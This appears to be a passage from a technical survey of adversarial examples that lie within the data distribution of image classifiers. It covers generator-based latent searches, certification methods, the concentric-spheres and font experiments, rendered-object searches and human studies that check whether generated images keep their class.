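The floor is more open to error, because it rises with every input whose errors the latent search misses. If the search found no errors, the measured in-distribution robustness would equal clean accuracy, which is 83.4% for TRADES on ImageNet10, slightly above the 81.8% ceiling. A figure near the ceiling could therefore mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search failed, so the evidence that intrinsic robustness is high on this dataset is only as good as the latent search. The low unconstrained figures are firmer, because PGD found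 a misclassified image for each failure it counted, but they do not show how much better another classifier could do.

### What the theorems leave out about labels and newer generators

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* reached a similar conclusion without using a generator. It estimated directly from image datasets how much probability a set of images gains when it is expanded to include nearby images. The resulting upper limits on robustness were well above what robust classifiers achieve, so this growth cannot be the only cause of their vulnerability.

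Zhang and Evans (2021) argue in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that such limits are too high because they ignore where the true border between classes lies. Their example has two Gaussian clouds of points, one for each class. Of all classifiers with a small fixed error rate, the most robust one puts its errors at the end of one cloud farthest from the other class. Those points are the easiest to classify, so no sensible training method would produce such a classifier. The class-conditional ceiling has the same weakness, since it allows the errors in each latent space to form a half-space in any position.

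Zhang and Evans therefore require the hypothetical classifier to make its mistakes on ambiguous images. They score an image's ambiguity as one minus the share of human annotators who chose its official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. A 60–40 split in favor of the official label scores 0.8, and unanimous agreement with it scores 0. On CIFAR-10, the images that leading classifiers got wrong scored much higher than random images. Requiring similarly ambiguous errors greatly lowered the estimated ceilings. A classifier that didn't err mainly on ambiguous images could still exceed these ceilings, so they apply only to classifiers like those that training produces now. The result also complicates the search for adversarial examples, because a small perturbation may change an ambiguous image's true class.

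All the experiments above used GANs. For diffusion models, *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) establishes an approximate version of the property the theorems need. They assume that the denoising process is a contraction, meaning that it brings different starting points closer together. Within each class, any quantity that changes no faster than the image does then stays close to its average, and deviations beyond a scale $\sigma$ become exponentially rare. The distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one is such a quantity. If a fixed share of a class is misclassified, nearly all images of that class must therefore lie within a few multiples of $\sigma$ of a misclassified one.

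This forces errors to be close only if $\sigma$ is small compared with the images. Ghane and colleagues found that in each class a few directions account for much of the variation in diffusion-generated images, and the variation along the rest falls off as a power law. For a Gaussian with such a spectrum, $\sigma$ is comparable to the typical size of the variation and doesn't shrink as pixels are added. So the premise of the theorems may well hold for diffusion models without making the resulting limits any tighter.

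### Guarantees over regions of latent space

Showing that a particular classifier is robust requires a proof that some region contains no errors, which neither an upper limit on robustness nor a failed search provides. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) gives such proofs for line segments in latent space. An updated version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve.

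The method takes the codes of two images, such as a face and its mirror image, and follows every point on the line segment between them through the decoder and the classifier. Both networks consist of linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. A linear layer keeps a segment straight, and a ReLU bends it wherever a value crosses zero, so after many layers the segment has become a chain of many short pieces. Tracking every piece gives an exact answer but can exhaust the computer's memory, so the verifier encloses groups of small neighbouring pieces in boxes and tracks the boxes instead. Each box contains all the points on its pieces and possibly others, so a proof that holds for the whole box also holds for the pieces.

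Each piece and box carries the share of the original segment that it represents. In one example, a box with 60% of the segment lies wholly inside the region for the right answer and the remaining piece crosses the boundary, so the right answer holds for at least 60% of the segment. Standard verifiers fail on this task because they enclose the possible images in a single convex shape. Any convex shape that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which the generator never produces and the classifier may well get wrong.

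Mirman and colleagues tested this on 64 by 64 pixel faces from CelebA, with a network that detects 40 attributes such as baldness. For 100 pairs of faces with matching attributes, they bounded the average share of the segment on which the detected attributes stayed the same. The upper and lower bounds, computed in under 30 seconds, differed by less than 0.002. Random sampling offers only statistical confidence, and it often ran out of time before reaching that precision. As a face turned to its mirror image, 32 of the 40 attributes provably never changed. When they added a moustache to another face, 30 provably stayed the same. The "no beard" attribute held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the way. That change may not be an error, because some people would call a face with a moustache bearded.

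A line has no volume in a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions, so an error could lie right beside it, and the result gives no lower bound on $r_Z$. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) certifies a wider range of changes, but it too treats each change as a direction in latent space. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead verifies full-dimensional regions with flat sides. It joins a decoder $D$ to a driving controller $F$ and analyses the combined network $F(D(z))$, which has far fewer inputs than an image has pixels. If such a region contained every code within $\rho$ of $z$, and the verifier proved that a classifier gave one label throughout, then $r_Z$ would be at least $\rho$.

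Even that would not give a lower bound on $r_{\mathrm{in}}$, because distant codes can produce nearly identical images. A proof of such a bound would have to cover every code in the latent space whose image falls within the chosen distance.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which verifies networks against realistic shifts in the data, acknowledges that the guarantee also depends on how good the generator is. A successful proof covers only what the generator can produce. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, and someone has to inspect it to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

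Randomised smoothing of latent codes scales more easily to large generators such as StyleGAN and BigGAN, but it certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the original. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, two very different classifiers of BigGAN images kept 100% accuracy at every noise level and had almost identical certified radii, probably because the number of samples limits how large a radius can be certified. With 1,000 draws and a noise level of 0.3, the certified radius is at most about 0.75, even if a classifier gives the same answer on every draw, so the method cannot distinguish two classifiers that both reach that maximum.

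Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, measure how the 500 training images most similar to each image vary, without using a generator. They then add noise that is strong along directions in which these neighbours differ and almost absent along others. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions in which the data varies most. For classifying whether CelebA faces are smiling, certified accuracy at a noise level of 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, which adds equal noise in all directions. For ImageNet images that a network had first converted to a list of concepts, the figures were 63.8% and 0%.

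The same noise level can add different amounts of noise in the two methods, because the new method multiplies it by the local spread of the data. The certified regions are also small. With the 100 samples per image that Niazi and colleagues used, the radius at this noise level cannot exceed about 0.75 times the local spread, while a typical neighbour lies about 22 times the local spread from the centre of its group. In pixel space, the ellipsoid can also include blends of faces that could not be real photographs. The proof keeps the original image's noise pattern fixed as the input moves, but a system that received the altered image would look up that image's neighbours and use different noise, so the certificate does not cover its answer.

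## Experiments where the true data distribution is known

When a search uses a learned generator, a misclassified input that appears to be in-distribution may be one that the real data would never contain. Experimenters can check this if they produce all the data themselves with a formula or a renderer. They can test whether the same formula or renderer could have produced the misclassified input, and they know which class the input was made from. The drawback is that the inputs are points on spheres, printed letters or computer graphics instead of photographs.

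### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first known as *Adversarial Spheres*), used a very simple distribution of points in 500-dimensional space. Points in one class have length 1 and points in the other have length 1.3, so a classifier only has to measure length. The experimenter draws a point by rescaling a standard Gaussian vector to one of these lengths, so the generator is exact.

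A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. This puts its error rate on either sphere below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. PGD then perturbed the points themselves, rescaling each one to its original length after every step. The rescaling keeps each point on its own sphere, so any error the search finds is in-distribution and its true class is unchanged. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a starting point to the error found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

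A second network shows how errors can be so close and yet so rare. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a rotation of the axes its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is the rotated input and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the weights. The network is perfect exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 = 0.592$ and 1, so nobody has to search for errors to know whether they exist. With unlimited training data, the network became perfect. With a million training points it still passed 20 million random tests, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (325 of 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure). Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at $10^{-11}$ in one place and $10^{-20}$ in another.

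At a random point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is about 0.8, the network classifies the point correctly even if many individual coefficients are wrong. But if one coefficient is 1.2, an inner-sphere point on that axis has a sum of 1.2, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but a gradient search moves towards it. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors.

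"Adversarial Spheres" uses the same kind of isoperimetric argument as Fawzi and colleagues to limit how far a classifier's errors can be from typical data. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner of two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

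Sixty trained networks of three designs came close to this limit. A few appeared to exceed it slightly, which Gilmer and colleagues attributed to noise and to PGD not always finding the closest error.

The theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable on this dataset, because a classifier that separates the spheres at length 1.15 makes no errors on the data, so no data point is near a misclassified one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe the result as applying even to an optimal classifier in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres and notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere, because two outer points are typically further apart (1.84) than an outer point is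 from an inner one (1.64).

### Letters from a thousand fonts

Stutz and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. They applied 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation to each letter in each font, which made 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. The transformation code is differentiable, so it serves as an exact decoder. A latent search can change the six transformation parameters while keeping the letter the same.

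They found that ordinary attacks move images off the data surface at nearly a right angle. To measure this, they searched for the closest image to each adversarial image that the decoder could produce with the same letter and font. They ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the six numbers, and more steps did not improve the result. The distance to the closest image was almost the full length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, where the true surface is unknown, they approximated it by the flat subspace through an image's 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

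This measurement is weaker evidence about classifiers than it may seem, because random noise would give nearly the same result. A random direction in 784 dimensions has only about $\sqrt{6/784} = 9\%$ of its length along a six-dimensional surface. For a 50-dimensional surface the figure is about 25%, but the perpendicular part is still 97% as long as the whole. The measurement establishes that the attacked images are off the data, but showing that the classifier is unusually fragile in perpendicular directions would require comparing how far an attack must go along the surface and perpendicular to it.

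Stutz and colleagues also found errors on the surface by searching the transformation numbers. They report most of their success rates only in plots. Against fully connected networks without adversarial training, the ordinary attack succeeded on nearly 100% of images regardless of training set size. The on-surface success rate fell along with the test error as the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images. When they tested adversarial images made for one network on another, both success rates dropped sharply, in some cases from 80% or more to 10% or less.

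FONTS also allows a direct comparison between learned decoders and the true one. With the true decoder, the adversarial letters were visibly shifted, sheared or turned. With decoders learned from the same images, the changes were less pronounced and often affected the boldness or details of a letter. EMNIST has no known true decoder, but the examples from learned decoders lay closer to the nearest-neighbour subspace than ordinary adversarial examples did. The link between the success of on-surface attacks and test error was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Stutz and colleagues think this is because the learned decoders' examples on Fashion-MNIST were not close enough to real errors.

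They also tried a single learned generator for all classes, and reduced the limit on each latent number from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the true class from changing. Some images still crossed a class boundary. Even the exact decoder doesn't completely prevent this. The decoder fixes the letter, but FONTS includes rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, and an H on its side can look like an I with serifs. Fixing the letter therefore doesn't guarantee that an image meets their definition.

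The check is easy with a simpler distribution. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used a synthetic dataset to argue that accuracy and robustness conflict. Stutz and colleagues analyse a version with two numbers per input. The first is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The second is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 3 for one label and −3 for the other. The attacker may move the second number from 3 to −3. The odds then favour the other label by more than 7 million to one, even if the first number still matches the original label. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore right, and the altered input is not an adversarial example by Stutz and colleagues' definition.

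### Rendered objects and CMA-Search

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used images closer to photographs, which they rendered from three-dimensional models. They took 40 models from each of 11 object categories and rendered each model about 1,000 times, with a plain material and a constant background. Ten numbers describe the camera's position, direction, orientation and field of view, and 11 numbers describe each of the scene's one to four lights. They drew all these numbers from known ranges, so any setting within those ranges is in-distribution.

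Gradient descent through the renderer struggled to find errors, which they attribute to the small number of scene parameters. CMA-Search instead uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES:

1. Start from the camera settings of a correctly classified image and place a Gaussian distribution around them.
2. Draw a batch of new settings from this Gaussian, render each one and classify the images.
3. If the classifier gets any image wrong, return its settings.
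4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the probability that the classifier gave the correct category. Move the Gaussian's centre towards those with the lowest probability, and stretch its shape along the directions that lowered it.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

The search over lights works the same way. Madan and colleagues say that constraints keep the results in-distribution, though their published pseudocode has no step that does this.

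The table gives each network's accuracy on new images of the training objects, followed by the share of correctly classified images for which CMA-Search found an error. The average change is a percentage of the parameter range. Two of the networks were designed to be insensitive to sideways shifts, and the last three are transformers.

| Network | Accuracy | Errors found, camera | Average change | Errors found, lights | Average change |
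|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

These networks are far less accurate than the ones trained on spheres. If a network is 75% accurate and its errors are evenly spread, ten random scenes will include at least one error 94% of the time, so the high success rates are unsurprising. Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and the camera success rate is −0.95. Each rate is based on 20 images in each of 10 repeats, so differences of a few points mean little.

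The result is interesting because the changes are so small, but the percentages can mislead. The camera is between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre of the scene. If the range means the full width of 16 units, a change of 1.83% is about 0.3 units. That is a slight move for a distant camera, but more than half the distance to the centre for the closest one. Like latent robustness $r_Z$, the percentage measures a change in the settings, not in the image. The category is known only in the sense that the renderer drew that object, and people may be unable to tell what it is from some angles.

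Madan and colleagues also tested CMA-Search on a simpler problem, in which the two classes fill two separate cubes and almost all the networks had over 99% accuracy. The search found in-distribution errors from nearly every starting point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million points were not enough. On the spheres, PGD had found no errors in tests with 90 or fewer dimensions. It may have missed errors there, but the datasets differ, so these results don't directly compare the two searches.

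One network trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions was robust. Repeating the search on it gave an average success rate of 14%. The rate was 8% after retraining with new data and the same initial weights, but 99% after retraining with the original data and new initial weights. Networks with nearly identical test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in their robustness to in-distribution adversarial examples.

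In plots of the cube networks, the errors formed a continuous band next to the class border. Madan and colleagues take this as support for the theory that in-distribution errors arise because, in high-dimensional spaces, most data lie close to a true class border and the learned border is slightly misplaced. They could not make such plots for rendered objects, where the border is hard to define, and the misclassified scenes showed no clear pattern in camera position or lighting. The rendered images show that errors exist close to correctly classified scenes, but they provide little evidence for or against this explanation.

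### Whether adversarial examples leave the data

Several defences use a generative model to reject or repair suspicious inputs. They assume that adversarial examples lie far from the data, which *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) calls the "off-manifold" conjecture. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a way this could happen. In their model, the network's decision boundary stays close to the surface on which the data lie, with small dents that put each image on the correct side, so a tiny step perpendicular to the surface crosses the boundary.

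*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a related result for data that lie in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the change lies within the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial values, which can make the network's output change steeply in perpendicular directions. An attacker can use the same perpendicular direction against every input.

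The theorem that guarantees such a perturbation requires many more perpendicular directions than neurons. For 28-dimensional data in a 784-dimensional space, it covers networks with at most three hidden neurons. A separate theorem, which shows only that the perpendicular gradient is large, does not limit the network's width.

In an experiment with those dimensions, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points from a sphere and ran three versions of PGD: one that could move only within the data's subspace, one that could move only perpendicular to it, and one that could move in any direction. Smaller initial weights made the network more robust to the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Attacks within the subspace can still leave the sphere, so this is a looser test than that of Gilmer and colleagues.

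The experiments support only one of the conjecture's two claims, that ordinary attacks tend to leave the data distribution. But searches on the spheres and among the exact transformations of letters found adversarial examples within the distribution too. The results on rendered scenes suggest the same, provided the search stayed within its ranges.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, describes where adversarial examples can exist. A classifier that is right on all the data has none if the data fill the whole input space. If the data leave gaps, it can have them only in the gaps. If there are gaps and the classifier also makes errors on the data, it can have them both on the data and in the gaps. Trained image classifiers almost always fall into this last case.

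A defence that perfectly detected improbable inputs would reject the ordinary adversarial letters, which have zero probability under the known distribution. But it would accept every error found on the spheres, since all points on a sphere are equally probable. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on the spheres dataset, no feature could identify an adversarial example as the product of tampering.

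### From built distributions to photographs

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their theorem could explain errors on MNIST digits, and found that it could not. They constructed an artificial set of errors, a half-space along the direction in which digits vary most, that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust. Another half-space, along a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of them but lay at an average distance of 0.084. On a sphere all directions are alike, so the error rate largely determines how far away errors can be, but on digits the distance also depends on where the errors are.

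*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested an assumption behind many such theorems, that each class is spread smoothly through pixel space. Using the same photographs at a series of resolutions, they found that the share of pixel space that real classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. Ordinary attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Their finding weakens theorems about pixel space more than those of Fawzi and colleagues, which assume a spread only over latent codes.

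A model can make no errors on millions of random samples and still misclassify points close to typical inputs, and this could be true of photographs too. The distances and error rates from the spheres and the success rates from rendered objects do not carry over to photographs.

One compromise is to fit a simple statistical model to real images and then treat it as the true data distribution. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) does this for MNIST with a mixture of Gaussians. Unlike with a GAN, it is practical to calculate an image's probability under this model, and therefore to work out the best possible classifier. The results are exact for the fitted model, but they apply to real digits only to the extent that the model matches the distribution of those digits.

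Madan and colleagues also applied their search to real ImageNet photographs, replacing the renderer with a model that predicts how a photograph would look from a slightly different position. They found small camera movements that led both a ResNet18 and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to misclassify the predicted image. They give examples but no success rate. They left out the blurred images that the view-prediction model sometimes produced, and acknowledge that they can't be sure the remaining ones are in-distribution. The journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), extends the findings to Co3D, a collection of real objects recorded from many angles.

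## Human checks that the images keep their class

When no formula or renderer supplies the true class of a misclassified generated image, an experimenter usually has to ask people what it shows. Zhao and colleagues did not ask this in their pilot. For *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Kushman and colleagues paid workers to name the class of every image their search produced.

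### Where one class turns into another

In a generator trained on all ten digits, moving the latent code in a straight line from one that gives a 5 to one that gives a 6 changes the image gradually. If most people start to call the image a 6 at 60% of the way along, but the classifier switches to 6 at 50%, the classifier mislabels the images in between. A search that stops at the first change in the classifier's label finds one of these errors.

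If the classifier switches at 70% instead, the search stops there and returns a 6 that the classifier labels correctly. It also misses the real errors, between 60% and 70%, because the classifier's label is still 5 there and the search only detects changed labels. An experimenter who didn't look at the images could report a 100% success rate even against a perfect classifier.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate images of digits on the decision boundaries of classifiers, and 246 participants labelled 19,943 of them. Participants disagreed about more than half of the images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two digits the experimenters had aimed for.

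Each image got only about six answers, so a single careless click could count as disagreement. Participants also had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, even if an image looked like none of them. Still, the answers show that many of these images have no clear class. An ordinary classifier's uncertainty barely predicted which ones people found ambiguous. For one network, the correlation between the two was 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network on human answers.

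### A search that starts from a random code

Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people classify correctly but a classifier misclassifies. It need not be close to an existing image. They generate images with an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator takes a code $z$ and an intended class $y_s$. They train a second network $c$, the auxiliary classifier, alongside the generator to predict the class of real and generated images.

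The search draws a random code $z^0$ and then uses gradient descent on $z$ to minimise

$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\right) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

Here $m$ is the number of latent coordinates, and $f(y \mid x)$ and $c(y \mid x)$ are the confidences that the target and auxiliary classifiers give to class $y$. The first term falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class $y_t$. The second term penalises any coordinate that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value, mainly to keep the images varied, since the search might otherwise keep returning the same image for each class. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended class. If the target classifier isn't fooled after a fixed number of steps, the search draws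 a new random code and tries again.

The second term is a weak constraint because it averages over the coordinates. With 100 coordinates and $\lambda_1 = 100$, moving one of them a full unit past the limit adds only 1 to the loss. The move offsets that increase if it multiplies the target's confidence in the wrong class by 2.7. Song and colleagues used the third term only on house numbers and faces, and set $\lambda_2$ to 0 in all the MNIST experiments.

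Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each image by choosing a class, or "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The majority answer counted as the truth. It matched the official label for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. Song and colleagues chose digits and the gender of faces because workers would find clothing or CIFAR-10 images more ambiguous, so this accuracy may not carry over to harder tasks.

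### How many images the workers accepted

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, the search produced 1,000 misclassified images of each digit. Workers agreed with the intended class for 86.6% of the images misclassified by the first and 88.8% of those misclassified by the second. For the digit 1, agreement was only 48.3% and 57.3%. The next lowest was the digit 7, at about 81% for both. Leaving out the 1s raises the averages to 90.8% and 92.3%.

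Song and colleagues give no reason for the poor result on 1s. A 1 is often a single stroke, so a small addition may turn it into another digit. The published rates also combine images that workers assigned to another class with those they marked "N/A", which are more likely to be generator failures.

The paper argues on theoretical grounds that the classifier should usually be at fault. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, and a classifier has the reverse. For a random linear map, an upper bound on the average change per output grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs, so the generator should be the more stable of the two. But trained networks are neither linear nor random, and comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which actual change is smaller. Workers also rejected more than half of the 1s found against the first classifier, which is a direct counterexample.

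These results are consistent with the certificates. A certificate guarantees that changing each pixel of one given image by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot make the classifier mislabel it. Kolter and Wong's defence provides this guarantee for 94.2% of the MNIST test images. A newly generated digit can differ from every test image by much more than 0.1 in some pixels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

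The percentages also measure different things. A small perturbation could fool the classifier on at most 5.8% of test images, whereas 88.8% is the share of images that workers accepted after the search had kept only misclassified ones. The 88.8% doesn't measure how often the classifier errs on generated digits in general. It also doesn't measure in-distribution robustness $r_{\mathrm{in}}$, because there is no original image to measure a distance from.

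Song and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained networks, this time choosing the wrong class in advance. Workers accepted 85.2% of the images on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN house numbers and 91.1% on CelebA faces. In a variant where the search could also add a little noise directly to the pixels, the rates were 85.0%, 91.6% and 86.7%. The noise takes the image outside the generator's range, so these results are weaker evidence of in-distribution errors.

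To test whether the errors carry over to other classifiers, the researchers gave those classifiers the MNIST images that workers had accepted. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Accepted images | Accepted images with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
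| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan defence | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter–Wong defence | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without the added noise, the other classifiers label most of the images correctly. This supports the workers' judgement that the digits kept their class, and suggests that most of the errors are specific to the target classifier. Between 5% and 23% of the images also fooled a second classifier.

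An image can keep its class and still look artificial. In another test, workers saw a generated adversarial image beside a real digit and had to pick out the artificial one. They were right 76.8% of the time for images found against the first certified classifier and 78.2% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. For ordinary PGD images with perturbations large enough to succeed about as often, they were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The latent search's images therefore looked more natural than PGD's, but people could still usually tell them from real digits.

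### Generators that ignore the requested class

A class-conditional generator is trained to produce images of the requested class, but it may produce something else. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They ran an evolutionary search on latent codes, starting from images that the classifier labelled with the requested class. The GANs received the class directly, and the diffusion models received it in a text prompt. Two assessors from a pool of 364 judged each misclassified image.

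The table gives results for the larger of two initial step sizes. An image counts as valid if both assessors thought it belonged to the task at all, for example that it was a handwritten digit of some kind.

| Data | Generator | Misclassified images found | Valid | Valid and kept the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
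| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Of the 861 images in the table, only 291, about a third, count as valid errors of the classifier. Another 251 were valid but did not keep the intended class. The true number of errors may be somewhat higher, because Maryam and colleagues left out images when the two assessors disagreed about their validity.

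On MNIST, the acceptance rate for the GAN is 44%, about half the rate Song and colleagues reported for their GAN. The two studies use different generators, searches, target classifiers and voting rules, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the gap shows that an acceptance rate from one set-up can't replace a human check in another.

### Auxiliary classifiers that share the target's errors

Requiring a second classifier to recognise the intended class takes almost no extra effort. Song and colleagues "hypothesize" that their auxiliary classifier's errors are relatively uncorrelated with the target's, but they didn't test this. Both networks learn from much of the same data, and the transfer results show that different classifiers share some errors.

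If the search reaches a genuine 5 that both networks label a 6, the third term of the loss pushes the search away from it, even though this is exactly the kind of error the experimenter wants to find. Errors that many classifiers share are most likely to be lost this way. If the image has instead become a 6, and the target labels it correctly but the auxiliary classifier still labels it a 5, the search accepts the image and counts the auxiliary classifier's mistake as the target's.

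The search looks for images on which the two networks disagree, and either network may be wrong. One of the methods Wei and colleagues used to produce ambiguous digits has nearly the same objective, since it steers one classifier towards a 3 and another towards a 7. An auxiliary classifier may therefore lead the search towards images that people also disagree about. The published results don't show how much the auxiliary classifier helps, because Song and colleagues never ran the same attack with and without it.

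In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic, so the method needs human evaluation. But when they reran the attack on 16 MNIST classifiers, they reported success rates of 43.6% to 87.8% without a human vote, so those rates can include images that changed class.

### Small changes

Limiting how far the latent code can move makes a change of class less likely, but no single limit prevents it everywhere in the latent space. Even the tighter of Stutz and colleagues' limits let some images cross a true class boundary. A smaller limit also makes the search miss valid errors that lie further from the starting code.

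Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger initial step made images less valid or less likely to keep their class. But this comparison doesn't test a small radius, because in both settings the search doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress, so it could travel far even if it started with small steps.

Limiting how much the image changes may work better. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* presents HyNeA, a method that keeps the latent code fixed and adjusts an auxiliary network attached to the diffusion model, while penalizing changes in pixels. People judged that 78.7% of its ImageNet images kept their class, compared with 46.3% for a method that recombines and mutates diffusion codes and 28.7% for one that mixes a StyleGAN code with a code from another class.

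The ranking is plausible, since HyNeA's images also stayed closest to their originals, but the numbers come from very little data. Only 20 people gave valid responses, their agreement was at most fair, and the 46.3% comes from four images. The study also asked each person whether the named object was present, which is more leading than asking what the image shows.

### What a vote can settle

Human votes come closest to the definition of the true class, but the vote of a small panel is unreliable when opinion is divided. If 60% of people would call an image a 6 and 40% would call it a 5, a majority of five workers will still call it a 5 about 32% of the time. Such close cases may be common in the data of Song and colleagues, where all five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, and checking for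 it can remove many participants. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their 400 participants after planting test questions among the images.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier human studies, including that of Song and colleagues, for leaving out safeguards such as attention checks and calculations of how many participants they needed. Their definition of an adversarial example requires that the most common human label stay the same. It also requires that the original image have exactly one correct label and that the classifier got it right. Without these conditions on the original image, an attacker could claim success by returning an image that was already misclassified, or by changing the classifier's answer from one correct label to another.

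One experiment with 346 participants tested only whether people notice the alterations made by six attacks. For every attack, including three that use diffusion models, participants rated the altered images as clearly less real than unaltered ones. These ratings do not show how many images changed class.

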